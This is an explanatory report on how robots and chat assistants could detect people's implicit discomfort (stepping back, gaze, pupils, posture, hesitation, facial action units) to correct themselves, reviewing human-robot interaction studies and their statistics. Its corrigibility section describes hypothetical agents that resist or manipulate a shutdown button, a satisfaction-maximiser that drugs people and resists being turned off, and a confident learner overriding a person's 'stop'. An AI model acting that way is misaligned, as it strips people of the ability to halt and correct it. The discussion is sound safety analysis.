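# Using People's Implicit Discomfort to Correct Robots and Conversational AI

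## What an implicit discomfort signal is and what it could correct

People interacting with a machine often show that something is wrong before they say so, if they say so at all. They step back from a robot, stop mid-sentence, grimace, or reword a request to a chat assistant. Researchers in human-robot interaction, and some who train AI systems on human feedback, want machines to detect this behaviour and adjust their own in response. The interest is partly practical, since a household robot that frightens people is a poor one even if it never touches them. It also comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about whether people will remain able to correct and stop the systems they build.

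Suppose a home robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the table, past a woman in a chair. As the pan comes near, she leans back and stops talking mid-sentence, but she doesn't tell the robot to do anything. The route may be safe, with half a metre to spare, and she may even know that. In another house, a man asks a chat assistant to draft a letter to his landlord. He reads the draft, types "ok, I guess", and then rephrases his request without saying that the draft was bad. An onlooker in either house would suspect that something had gone wrong but wouldn't be sure what.

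### Signals and commands

An explicit command is a word, gesture or button press meant to instruct the machine, such as "stop". An implicit signal is behaviour that is not meant to instruct the machine but carries information about how the person is reacting to what it does. The woman's lean is a clear example. The landlord letter is harder to classify because the man typed his words to the assistant on purpose.

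Schmidt's early definition of implicit interaction, in *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context*, would exclude the man because it covers only actions that the user does not primarily aim at a computer but that the computer takes as input. Schmidt's example was a rubbish bin that scans the barcodes of empty packaging and suggests a shopping list. Serim and Jacucci (2019), in *Explicating "Implicit Interaction"*, found five meanings of "implicit" in use and proposed applying the word to a pairing of one input with one effect instead of to the whole act. For example, someone who walks into a room with a motion sensor enters on purpose but switches on the light without meaning to. Under this proposal, the man's second request is explicit as an order for new text and implicit as evidence about the old text, which seems right.

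Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, instead call feedback explicit when the machine can use it directly, like the value of a slider, and implicit when a statistical model must interpret it first. By this definition, even a spoken complaint is implicit. They classify intent separately, and include feedback that people give unintentionally, such as grimacing at a robot that cleans the furniture wrongly. For correction, intent seems the more useful distinction, because a person who complains aloud has tried to intervene and will expect a result, whereas a person who grimaces has not tried anything yet.

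An implicit signal can become an explicit one. If the woman learns that the robot halts whenever she leans back, she may start leaning back to halt it, which makes the posture a command. Serim and Jacucci cite an experiment in which two remote users could control a shared workspace only indirectly, through their conversation, and ended up changing the conversation to control the workspace. Tone of voice further blurs the distinction between implicit and explicit signals. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, points out that "good job robot" in a sarcastic tone doesn't necessarily mean the robot did a good job.

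### Discomfort and its neighbours

Discomfort is an unpleasant state of unease, fear or wish to withdraw. This report is about discomfort caused by what a machine does or is about to do. A correction signal is evidence from a person that the system should stop or change what it is doing. Every "stop" is a correction signal, but only some discomfort is. People sometimes feel uneasy for reasons unrelated to the machine, and they can want a change without feeling uneasy, as the man with the letter may if he simply finds it flat.

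A robot can also cause discomfort without malfunctioning. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) distinguishes physical safety, which means preventing harm through contact, from psychological safety, which means avoiding stress and discomfort. The carers, therapists and relatives interviewed for the paper treated both as things a robot owes residents. A pan that clears the woman's shoulder by half a metre is physically safe but may still make her uncomfortable.

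Several states other than discomfort produce similar visible behaviour, including surprise, which can be pleasant. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot made mistakes, some of which the researchers had programmed in, and customers who had seen it fail on an earlier visit reacted visibly when it succeeded. One said, "Oh it worked this time". A detector that flagged every strong reaction would have flagged that one, even though there was nothing to correct.

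Confusion can look even more like a complaint. Candon recorded people's faces while they played a version of Space Invaders alongside an artificial teammate, and one player looked noticeably confused and upset. She was reacting to losing a life for the first time and not understanding where her spaceship had gone, not to anything the teammate had done.

A robot should respond to boredom by doing less of the same thing or doing it faster, and rarely by keeping more distance. A yawn while a robot folds its tenth towel may suggest boredom rather than fear, but it is weak evidence. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) notes that people also yawn for bodily reasons. Disengagement is a withdrawal of attention, whatever its cause. At the coffee robot, people used their phones in 38% of interactions for reasons unrelated to any error, and looked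 away in 56%, typically because somebody was walking past. But people also drifted off after the robot had failed more than once, so a glance at a phone may mean either indifference or lost patience.

Some behaviours in the hallway distinguished errors better. People grimaced after nine of the 43 errors and froze after six, and the researchers saw neither reaction outside errors. Smiling did not help identify errors, since it appeared at 60% of them and in 62% of interactions overall. These counts are small, come from one hallway, and concern errors, which only partly overlap with discomfort. Customers treated the robot's tight grip on the paper cup as a mistake, although its designers had intended it.

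"Comfortability", a concept from Italian research on humanoid robots, is closer to the state that a robot would need to detect. In *Can Robots Elicit Different Comfortability Levels?*, Redondo, Vignolo and colleagues define it as approval or disapproval of a situation that arises from a social interaction, which affects the person's desire to stay in the interaction or withdraw. It is narrower than comfort, which objects such as furniture can also provide. They asked people to imagine a television interview on a sensitive topic and rate how they would feel after various remarks. One hundred people read the remarks, and 96 others watched videos of iCub, a child-sized humanoid, delivering ten of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely uncomfortable) to 7, the rude lines in the videos averaged about 2.5 and the kind ones 5.7. Ratings of comfortability differed from ratings of engagement and confidence.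 The lowest scores also came with different emotions. Anger dominated some ratings of a question about the guest's "stupid values", and shame dominated some ratings of a question about whether the guest had farted.

That is useful to a designer because a machine might register that someone wants to leave without having to name the emotion. It would still need more information to respond well, since an angry guest may want an apology and an ashamed one a change of subject. The participants imagined the encounter and filled in a questionnaire, so the study supports the concept but provides little evidence about whether anyone could see comfortability in a live face. The concept fits the woman near the pan well, but it fits the man with the letter only if he is close to giving up on the assistant.

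### What a system could do with the sign

When the woman leans, the robot could stop for a second or two, until she settles or speaks. It doesn't need to infer what she wants, because a fixed rule can link the posture to a stop. A false alarm would do little harm beyond letting her dinner cool. The chat assistant's nearest equivalent is to ask what was wrong with the last draft before writing another full one.

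The robot could also use the lean to update its estimate of what she prefers. Perhaps she wants hot things to pass behind the counter, or wants a warning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a similar learner, which uses live facial reactions to update the probabilities it assigns to possible reward functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is to the person). Errors matter more here than in pausing. If the woman leaned back because of a draught, an unnecessary pause is over in moments, but a mistaken lesson about pans may affect the robot's route every evening.

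A robot could pause at every flinch and learn her tastes perfectly without accepting her authority to stop it. If she has that authority, the robot stops when she tells it to, whether or not it estimates that she wants it to stop, and it does nothing to make it harder for her to tell it. The rule that makes the robot pause doesn't specify who decides when the pan moves again. The learning process treats her reactions as evidence about a goal that the robot keeps pursuing, and other evidence can outweigh them. After a hundred dinners at which she relaxed once the food arrived, a sufficiently confident learner might dismiss her "stop" as passing nerves and finish the trip. Success at pausing and learning therefore doesn't establish that people can stop the system. People can also stop a system that doesn't detect discomfort at all, such as a bench saw with a good emergency switch.

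### Corrigibility

AI-safety researchers call this last property corrigibility. A corrigible system lets people stop, correct or change it and does not resist. The idea in its present form comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper first released in October 2014 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. Robert Miles suggested the word. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Nayebi (2026) describes the aim more briefly as a system that remains open to correction,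 shutdown or modification if it goes astray.

A machine that pays close attention to human dissatisfaction need not meet all these requirements, as a deliberately simple example from Soares and colleagues shows. Programmers build a system to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction, and assume that if it does something alarming they can just let it see how unhappy they are. The system then has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would also be expected to resist attempts to turn it off and end the drugging. The system treats human displeasure only as information about the quantity it is maximising, and a shutdown would lower that quantity.

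The same paper works the incentive out in a small model. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Let c be the agent's payoff for shutting down after a press, and v the value it expects from carrying on if it has interfered and no press comes. Suppose that interfering with the button costs the agent an amount χ and lowers the chance of a press by δ, and that without interference the chance of no press would be q. The agent gains by interfering whenever

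δ(v − c) > qχ.

If c is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the button from being pressed. By a symmetric argument, it will accept a loss to cause the press if c is too high. The same inequality applies to any event that triggers a halt, such as a frown. An agent whose c is too low therefore has a reason to prevent frowns, which it could do by behaving better or by manipulating the person's facial expression.

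How much of this applies to a kitchen robot is debatable. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make simple, less powerful agents shut down at a button press, and that the trouble starts with agents that can consider disabling the button or talking people out of using it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical even about advanced agents, and contends that existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to show that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system would be hard. Thorstad questions how likely resistance is, but this gives no reason to think that sensitivity to discomfort would rule it out.

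Thorstad also replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request", which a person may make in other ways. The woman's lean still would not count, because she was not requesting anything. Similarly, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), this is the only provision in the Act that requires builders to include the capacity to halt. It gives authority to a deliberate act by a designated person, whereas a flinch is not deliberate and can come from anyone.

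### Why commands are not enough

The most basic reason to use flinches even when a stop button is available is that many of the people a machine affects have no way to command it. Bremers and colleagues borrow the term "accidental users" for people who must deal with a technology they never chose to use. One bystander in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot on city streets, observed that passers-by normally have nowhere to interact with an autonomous robot. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a Korean study of how safe people feel around street robots, a woman in her thirties wrote that a humanoid made her especially uneasy because she could not tell what it was for. She has no app for it and does not know its name. Other people may be unable to give a command when they need to, such as a small child who doesn't have the words or a cook whose hands are full.

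People often don't use a command even when one is available. When Candon gave players buttons for praising or criticising a robot teammate, they rarely pressed them because they were busy playing. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people assemble a bench and pack boxes with a robot arm that sometimes made errors. A few disliked having to report the errors. One said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong", and was relieved when the robot caught a mistake by itself. Another had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it. Only a handful of people in a laboratory made these remarks, but the reluctance they describe is familiar, and the man who typed "ok, I guess" may share it.

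Commands also fail when the machine does not recognise them. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) transcribes a scene in which a man asks a robot to stop dancing and it keeps dancing. The robot tells him that he need only say "stop dancing". When he does, it replies that it cannot comply because it is not currently dancing, and everyone laughs. If the robot had been holding a pan, the man's face and posture would have been a useful second way to tell that he wanted it to stop.

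The evidence that implicit signals reveal errors sooner than deliberate reports is mixed. In the bench task, Stiber and colleagues' system detected errors from faces and involuntary remarks after 7.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for errors that the same users reported deliberately. In the packing task, they found no reliable difference.

These reasons support using implicit discomfort signals to supplement explicit feedback. They also count against treating the absence of complaint as consent. Metz and colleagues note that a system may interpret a lack of feedback as silent agreement. That inference is defensible only when the person could easily have objected, and the woman on the street could not.

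### From noticing to response

Correcting a machine through implicit discomfort takes five steps. A person notices what the machine is doing, the person reacts, sensors record the reaction, software interprets it, and the machine responds. Any step can fail even when the others succeed.

People have to notice an error before they can react to it. If the landlord letter cites a law that does not exist and the man does not know it, he will type "great, thanks", and the AI cannot detect the mistake from his reaction, however well it reads him. Noticing also takes time. Customers of the coffee robot first reacted an average of about 19 seconds after an error became visible, though the delay varied enormously. That is fast enough for a missing cup but far too slow for a hot pan, unless the robot moves in a way that lets people see early what it is going to do.

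Most people react once they notice an error. In the hallway, 42 of the 43 errors drew a visible or audible response. A camera can miss the reaction if it points the wrong way, and a chat assistant receives only the typed words, so it misses the man's sigh in his kitchen.

Interpretation has two parts, which Metz and colleagues write as a function φ that takes a measurement m and returns a target together with a value:

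φ(m) = (T, r).

Here T is the stretch of behaviour that the person is reacting to, and r is how good or bad they find it. Detectors tend to get attention for estimating r from a grimace or a smile, but T can be harder to identify. The woman may have leaned away because of the pan's heat, the arm's speed, or an unrelated text message. Experiments can measure how often detectors get such readings right, and *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reports discouraging results for faces in conversation.

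Stiber, Taylor and Huang's robot arm is one example of how to join the remaining links. Software extracts the user's facial movements from video and classifies, moment by moment, whether they look like a reaction to an error. If they do for more than half of a four-second window, the system checks whether the arm is moving or has moved in the previous three seconds, which is a crude test for T. If the arm has been still, the system ignores the reaction. Otherwise the arm pauses and the robot asks a neutral question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user answers that all is well, the system becomes less sensitive for a while.

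The response then gives the person something new to notice, and the chain starts again. This matters most when the machine has missed the early sign and carried on. Of 22 errors that the coffee robot did not immediately recover from, people reacted again to 14 as the consequences unfolded, and in nine of those cases the later reactions were more explicit. One customer said "Oh no" at a dropped capsule, then explained aloud why no coffee was going to come out.

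## Reading distance, posture, gaze, hesitation and facial expression

To check whether a robot has interpreted the woman's lean correctly, researchers need to know how she felt when she leaned. They score a detector against ground truth, the usual term for a record of what a person felt or what went wrong. They can ask the woman to report her comfort while the robot moves, give her a questionnaire afterwards, have outside coders judge a video of her, or record her heart rate, sweating or muscle activity. These methods often disagree, so a detector that scores well against one may do badly against another.

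### What people report and what observers see

A group at the University of Hertfordshire measured one such disagreement. In the summer of 2004, they invited 28 adults, one at a time, into a simulated living room with a human-sized robot called PeopleBot. Each person walked back and forth between a pile of books and a whiteboard, writing down titles, while the robot moved around and sometimes got in the way. During the task, the person held a small box with a slider that ran from a happy face to a sad one. Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn explain in *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions* that the box sent the slider's position to a computer about ten times a second, as a number from 0 (most comfortable) to 255.

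Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies*, compared the discomfort that seven people reported on a slider with the discomfort visible on video, across 12 robot behaviours. Two researchers coded the video. Of the 58 uncomfortable states that people reported, 31% matched discomfort seen by both coders, and 64% matched discomfort seen by at least one. Of the 25 uncomfortable states that both coders saw, 72% matched a slider report.

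Both 31% of 58 and 72% of 25 come to 18, so the two figures seem to describe the same 18 moments. When the coders agreed that someone was uncomfortable, they were usually right, but in 40 of the 58 states at least one coder missed the discomfort. In about 21 of those 40, neither coder saw anything.

This matters for camera-based detectors, which often learn from coders' labels. A detector that flagged a problem only when both coders did would catch just 31% of the problems people themselves reported. Flagging a problem when either coder did would raise this to 64%, presumably with more false alarms. A detector trained on people's own reports might beat the coders, since software could pick up movements that human observers overlook, but it would still miss discomfort that doesn't show on camera. When the robot moved behind them, some people turned to look at it or edged towards the whiteboard,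 but two of the seven just moved the slider and went on writing.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers chose these seven people because they had used the slider consistently and across its range, whereas most of the 28 forgot about it after the first task. The slider readings also contained errors, such as a change in comfort registered when one man took the cap off a pen. The videos sometimes show people moving the slider, which may have given the coders a hint that a detector would lack. I would be surprised if a larger study reproduced the 31% figure, and just as surprised if it found that discomfort nearly always shows.

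The other kinds of ground truth have their own weaknesses. A questionnaire reduces a whole encounter to one number and relies on memory. Outside observers' judgements depend on their viewpoint. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality judged the same robot paths from above, from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian (0.95 m from the robot as it passed) and from that of the furthest (2.53 m). They found the robot more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint than from above, so an engineer who labels paths on an overhead map will probably underrate how unpleasant some of them are. Physiological recordings require no self-report, but it is hard to infer comfort from pulse or skin readings, which is partly why Koay and colleagues chose a slider. *Methodological Issues of Annotating Vision Sensor Data using Subjects' Own Judgement* (Koay,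 Zivkovic and colleagues, 2006) applied people's own judgements of comfort to camera data from a robot that followed them.

### Distance

Proxemics is the study of how people use distance from others. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined the word in 1963, described four zones around a person: intimate (out to about 0.45 m), personal (to 1.2 m), social (to 3.6 m) and public (beyond that). Hall did not intend them as strict limits, and preferred distances vary by country. On average, people in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia prefer to keep more than 1.2 m from a stranger, while people in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria are content with less than 0.9 m.

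The zones apply only loosely to robots. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which 40% of participants were comfortable with a PeopleBot inside the intimate zone. Yet most of the seven participants in the Hertfordshire study were uncomfortable when the same type of robot came within 3 m while they were busy with a task, especially if it blocked their way or headed towards them. A fixed circle around each person would therefore be too large for some situations and too small for others.

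A robot can measure the gap with a depth camera or a lidar, which is a laser scanner. To detect someone stepping back, it also has to separate their movement from its own. If v is the person's velocity and u is an arrow of length one that points from the robot to the person, then

retreat speed = v · u,

which is positive while the person is moving away. This works for a pedestrian. The woman near the pan is sitting down, so she can only lean, and a system that tracks one point per person might register almost nothing. People also step back for reasons that have nothing to do with discomfort, such as making room or getting a better view.

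Much of the research on distance measures the encounter itself rather than the person's reaction to it. The most common measure is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between robot and person as they pass. Another is the projected time to collision, the time until they would collide if both kept the same speed and direction. In a head-on approach, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot two metres from someone standing still would reach them in about 1.4 seconds at 1.4 metres per second. At twice that speed it would take about 0.7 seconds, so the person would have half as long to get out of the way even though the distance is the same.

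Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, tested both measures with 32 volunteers in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. A robot drove towards each volunteer five times, at 1.4 metres per second for half of the volunteers and 2.8 for the rest. An operator steered the robot, but the volunteers believed it was autonomous. They rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable), averaging 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher.

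Comfort was modestly associated with time to collision (0.27), minimum distance (0.22) and speed (0.21), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 is the maximum. Comfort rose sharply at a minimum distance of around half a metre and then levelled off. The sideways gap at the moment of passing and the curvature of the robot's path were not reliably related to comfort.

Jafari and colleagues then built a composite predictor. It awards up to two points for each of six measures and predicts that the pedestrian is comfortable if the total is at least four. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable. For the 145 encounters with complete data, the results were:

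| | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted comfortable | 64 | 18 |
| Predicted uncomfortable | 31 | 32 |

The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 3.67. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. When the system predicted comfort, the odds that the person was comfortable were 64/18, or about 3.56. When it predicted discomfort, they were 31/32, or about 0.97. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, and a value of 1 would mean that the system's predictions were unrelated to whether the person was comfortable.

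An odds ratio of 3.67 does not make comfort 3.67 times as likely. The probability of comfort was 78% after one prediction and 49% after the other, which is about 1.6 times as high. For a robot that should change course when it makes people uneasy, the lower row of the table matters more. The predictor caught 32 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, a hit rate of 64%. Its false alarm rate, the share of unproblematic encounters that it flagged by mistake, was 31 out of 95, or 33%. So when it warned of discomfort, it was right about half the time. (These rates come from the counts above. The paper's own summary table appears to have swapped precision and recall.)

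The composite was right in 96 encounters, and always guessing "comfortable" would have been right in 95 but would have missed every uncomfortable pedestrian. The composite is therefore more useful than the comparison suggests, and overall accuracy is a poor measure when most people are comfortable. A simpler rule, which predicts discomfort whenever the robot comes within a metre, caught slightly more of the uncomfortable encounters (35) but raised 48 false alarms. All these figures are probably optimistic, because Jafari and colleagues set the points and thresholds using the same encounters on which they scored the predictors. They acknowledge that a proper test needs separate data.

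Because the predictor uses the robot's speed and path, it partly estimates how a typical person would feel about such an encounter. It has no input for whether this particular person flinched. Combined with a detector of reactions, it could help a robot treat an ambiguous movement more seriously when the encounter was likely to be unpleasant. Time to collision suits this role better than minimum distance, which is certain only after the robot has passed.

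### Gaze and pupils

A camera can estimate roughly where someone is looking from the direction of their head. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload*, do this for people assembling gearboxes with a robot arm. Their software identifies which area of the workspace the person is attending to, such as the parts store, the instructions or the robot, and counts a switch only after attention has settled on the new area for a minimum time. It measures how long people attend to each area and how often they switch.

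Those numbers don't distinguish a worried look from a practical one. Someone may watch a robot arm closely because it alarms them or because it is about to hand them a part. In the Hertfordshire living room, people who glanced over their shoulder at the robot were often uncomfortable, but a curious person would also have turned round.

Eye-tracking glasses provide more detail, including pupil size, which changes with arousal and mental effort. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) used them to study comfort near Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall with silicone skin on its face and hands. Nineteen people sat and chatted with the robot about hobbies, travel and films, and a language model generated its replies. They talked for three minutes at each of four distances, starting at 2 m and moving in to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m, and filled in a comfort questionnaire after each conversation.

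Average comfort fell only from 8.3 out of 10 at the furthest distance to 7.6 at the nearest. Distance had a statistically significant effect overall, but no two distances differed reliably. Everyone went through the distances in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of a closer robot from that of a longer conversation.

For each recording, the researchers summarised pupil size and gaze direction with figures such as the minimum, the average and the spread, and trained several models to tell comfortable recordings from the others. They tested each model on a person whose data it had not seen. The best was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the hit rate R with the precision P, which is the share of flags that are correct:

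F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Whether the tree's score of 0.73 is good depends on how common each label was. The published accuracy, precision and hit rate are consistent with a test set of 76 recordings, of which 49 belonged to the class being scored, and the tree identified 34 of them. A program that gave all 76 recordings this label without using the eye data would have scored 0.78, though with slightly lower accuracy (64% against the tree's 67%). The study therefore offers little evidence that gaze and pupils reveal comfort near a humanoid, although a larger study might find some.

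The tree relied most on the smallest pupil diameter in each recording. Kushina and colleagues connect narrow pupils with rest and relaxation, which is plausible, but pupils also narrow in bright light and when the eyes focus on something close. The researchers kept the lighting constant but deliberately brought the robot closer, so focusing alone could have changed the pupils. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which ten people talked to a human experimenter, the most informative feature was how lopsided the distribution of gaze points was. Because the best feature differed between these two small studies, designers can't yet rely on either feature.

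### Posture and upper-body movement

Software measures posture from the positions of a person's joints in a camera image. In *Recognition of arm and body postures as social cues for proactive HRI*, Sirithunge, Porawagamage and colleagues (2021) represent the limbs as vectors between joints, and a small neural network uses the angles between these vectors to classify the posture, for example as sitting or bending. Their robot observes these postures over time, estimates how relaxed or stressed the person is, and decides whether to approach and what kind of conversation to start.

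Identifying a posture is easier than interpreting it. Sirithunge and colleagues note that almost all postures change when a person's task changes. They also cite the familiar idea that people cross their arms when frustrated, but people do this when they are cold, too.

The Italian group that studies comfortability also tried to recognise it from live behaviour. Their iCub robot interviewed researchers for the institute's online magazine, first complimenting them, then interrupting, ignoring and misunderstanding them. For *Comfortability Recognition from Visual Non-verbal Cues* (2022), Lechuga Redondo, Sciutti and colleagues cut the videos of 26 interviews into 8,467 three-second clips. The clips were rated without sound and in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely uncomfortable) to 7. Software then reduced each clip to 118 numbers: 48 for the upper body, 34 for facial movements, 20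 for the head and 16 for gaze.

The best model classified 75% of clips correctly as uncomfortable or not, where guessing would give about 50%. Upper-body position alone reached 74%, so the face, head and gaze added very little. But clips from the same interview appeared in both the training set and the test set. When the researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training set, its accuracy fell to 57% on average and ranged from 27% to 81% depending on the person.

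Lechuga Redondo and colleagues suggest that people express discomfort differently and that 26 people were too few to cover the variety. The model may also have partly learned to recognise individuals. Its inputs included the average coordinates of the shoulders, arms and head, which depend on a person's build and how they sit. If someone was uncomfortable for most of an interview, the model could have classified many of their clips correctly just by recognising the person.

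Even the 75% figure measures only agreement with an annotator who watched silent clips, and the Hertfordshire results suggest that such an annotator would miss much of what the interviewees felt. This first attempt showed only that software can pick up some of what a human observer sees in a familiar person.

### Hesitation

People near a robot may freeze, slow down or change the path of their hand. Researchers have measured each of these reactions, though with different aims.

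Kirschner and colleagues looked for sudden involuntary movements. Twenty-nine people answered quiz questions on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm came towards them at unpredictable moments and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet. Two coders searched the videos for signs of startle and surprise, such as a twitch, a jerk of the shoulders, a freeze or an evasive movement of the head or trunk. The researchers measured how often people reacted this way at each combination of speed and distance. The coders also noticed smiles that followed a startle and seemed to express relief, which is another reason not to treat a smile as approval.

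Freezing is difficult to score automatically because a person concentrating on a quiz question also sits still. Kirschner and colleagues therefore used human coders, whom they judged to be still better than software at interpreting such signals in context.

Xiong and colleagues do measure stillness automatically. Their software looks for periods in which the hands move slowly for long enough to count as a pause, and divides the total by the length of the collaboration:

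hesitation = time in slow-hand pauses / time working with the robot.

The speed and duration thresholds adapt to the person's movements, and the software ignores pauses when the robot is not involved. Xiong and colleagues present the result as a sign of mental workload, which they don't equate with discomfort. Someone may pause because the robot makes them nervous, because they are working out which gear comes next, or because they are waiting for the arm to finish. If someone reaches for a part and then changes their mind, this measure would register only the pause that follows.

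Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, measured how far people's reaches bent away from a robot. Once a second, in time with beeps, participants slid a stylus 15 cm across a table to any point they chose on a target line. A robot arm beside them swept a padded stick towards their hand's usual path. The researchers measured the sideways distance between the start and end of each reach.

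In the most regular of the robot's three movement patterns, its stick came right up to the normal path of the hand every time, and people's reaches shifted by 41 mm on average. In the most irregular pattern, the stick stopped at varying distances from the path, 26 mm short on average. Reaches then shifted by 60 mm, even though the robot was usually further away. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a robot's movement causes discomfort.

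The experiment shows that people give an erratic robot more room, but it's less clear that they do so because they feel worse. The researchers had told them to avoid bumping into the robot, and a wider margin is sensible when nobody knows where the stick will stop. Their reported anxiety did not differ reliably between the three patterns, and across sessions it correlated with the size of the detour at only r = 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The researchers also recorded muscle activity and pulse, and found no significant trend in either. A detour may be a better sign of caution than of discomfort. For a robot that has to decide whether to move away, caution might be worth heeding even without discomfort.

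*Dance2Hesitate* (Bacula, 2026) provides recordings of acted hesitation, in which dancers reach for a Jenga tower with slight, significant and extreme hesitancy, both with their own arms and by guiding a robot's arm. The recordings were made to help robots express hesitancy. A detector could learn from them what hesitation looks like when someone wants an audience to see it, but a worker who is unsure about a robot isn't trying to show it.

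### Facial expression

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. As Lechuga Redondo and colleagues recount, Paul Ekman holds that each basic emotion has a core facial configuration, whereas Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that how an emotion is expressed varies with the situation, the person and the culture. Researchers can set that dispute aside by describing facial movements without naming an emotion. A facial action unit is one coded movement, such as a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose or a blink. Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the standard catalogue, the Facial Action Coding System, in 1978. The free software OpenFace can now estimate the strength of 17 action units at each moment of an ordinary video.

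Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, used these numbers to detect a robot's mistakes. Their later robot arm, which pauses and asks whether everything is going to plan, built on this work. Twenty-three people each believed they were teaching an arm to unpack boxes of pasta from a crate, but the researchers had programmed all its movements beforehand. The arm placed the first box correctly and dropped the second. The ground truth was the error itself, which the researchers could time from the video without asking anyone how they felt. That makes it more dependable than a comfort rating, but it also means the system learned to detect surprise at a dropped box, which may involve no discomfort.

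Three times a second, a small neural network uses the 17 numbers to predict whether the person's expression is a reaction to an error, and the software weights each prediction by the network's confidence. The software then adds up the last 11 weighted predictions, which cover 3.67 seconds, and reports an error if the total reaches 6. Adding them up prevents a single twitch from triggering a report, but it delays detection.

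People's faces changed half a second after the error began, on average, and the detector reported the error after about 3.25 seconds. A robot carrying a pan at half a metre per second would travel 1.6 metres in that time. Some of the delay comes from the detector's time window. A shorter window would make the detector respond faster, but it would also mistake more twitches for reactions. People went on reacting for almost 12 seconds, so the later parts of a reaction are still available after the error is reported.

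Stiber and colleagues trained their detector on data from 19 people. When they tested it on each of these people in turn, it found every error but also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. The recordings averaged a little over a minute, so this is about one false alarm every two minutes. That rate seems tolerable with one staged error per recording. But if a household robot made one mistake an hour and false alarms continued at the same rate, there would be about 30 false alarms for each real error.

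All the false alarms came from people reacting to something else the robot had done, such as placing an object correctly, or from their relief that it was working again. The software detected changes in a person's face but not whether the person was pleased. The lowered brow, which many people would expect to be the best sign of displeasure, was the only one of the 17 facial action units whose strength did not differ reliably between errors and other moments.

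Stiber and colleagues left four people out of the training data. Two had shown no visible reaction to the dropped box, although they said afterwards that they had noticed it. The detector missed both errors. The other two reacted to nearly everything the robot did and set off two false alarms per trial. The detector also fails when a hand covers the face, and taking the hand away can cause a false alarm. When five new people watched the arm sort pipes and make other kinds of mistakes, the average delay rose to about 6 seconds and the detector missed roughly a quarter of the errors.

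### Comparing the cues

The delays in this table come from the studies above and depend heavily on how the researchers set up their software. Nobody has counted the innocent causes, so the last column gives the one that seems most likely in everyday use.

| Cue | Sensor | Typical delay | Commonest innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping back | Depth camera or lidar | A fraction of a second once the person moves | Making room for the robot or another person |
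| Minimum distance | Depth camera or lidar | Final only after the robot has passed | A narrow corridor |
| Direction of gaze | Camera that tracks the head, or eye-tracking glasses | The time the gaze needs to settle | Something else worth looking at |
| Pupil size | Eye-tracking glasses | About two and a half minutes of recording for Kushina and colleagues | A change in light or mental effort |
| Posture and upper-body movement | Camera with software that finds the joints | Three seconds for Lechuga Redondo and colleagues | A change of task |
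| Pausing | Depth camera that tracks the hands | As long as a pause must last to count | Working out the next step |
| Reaching around the robot | Motion-capture cameras and markers | The end of each reach | Ordinary care to avoid a collision |
| Facial movement | Ordinary camera | Three to six seconds for Stiber and colleagues | A reaction to something the robot did correctly |

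## Testing whether the reading holds across people and settings

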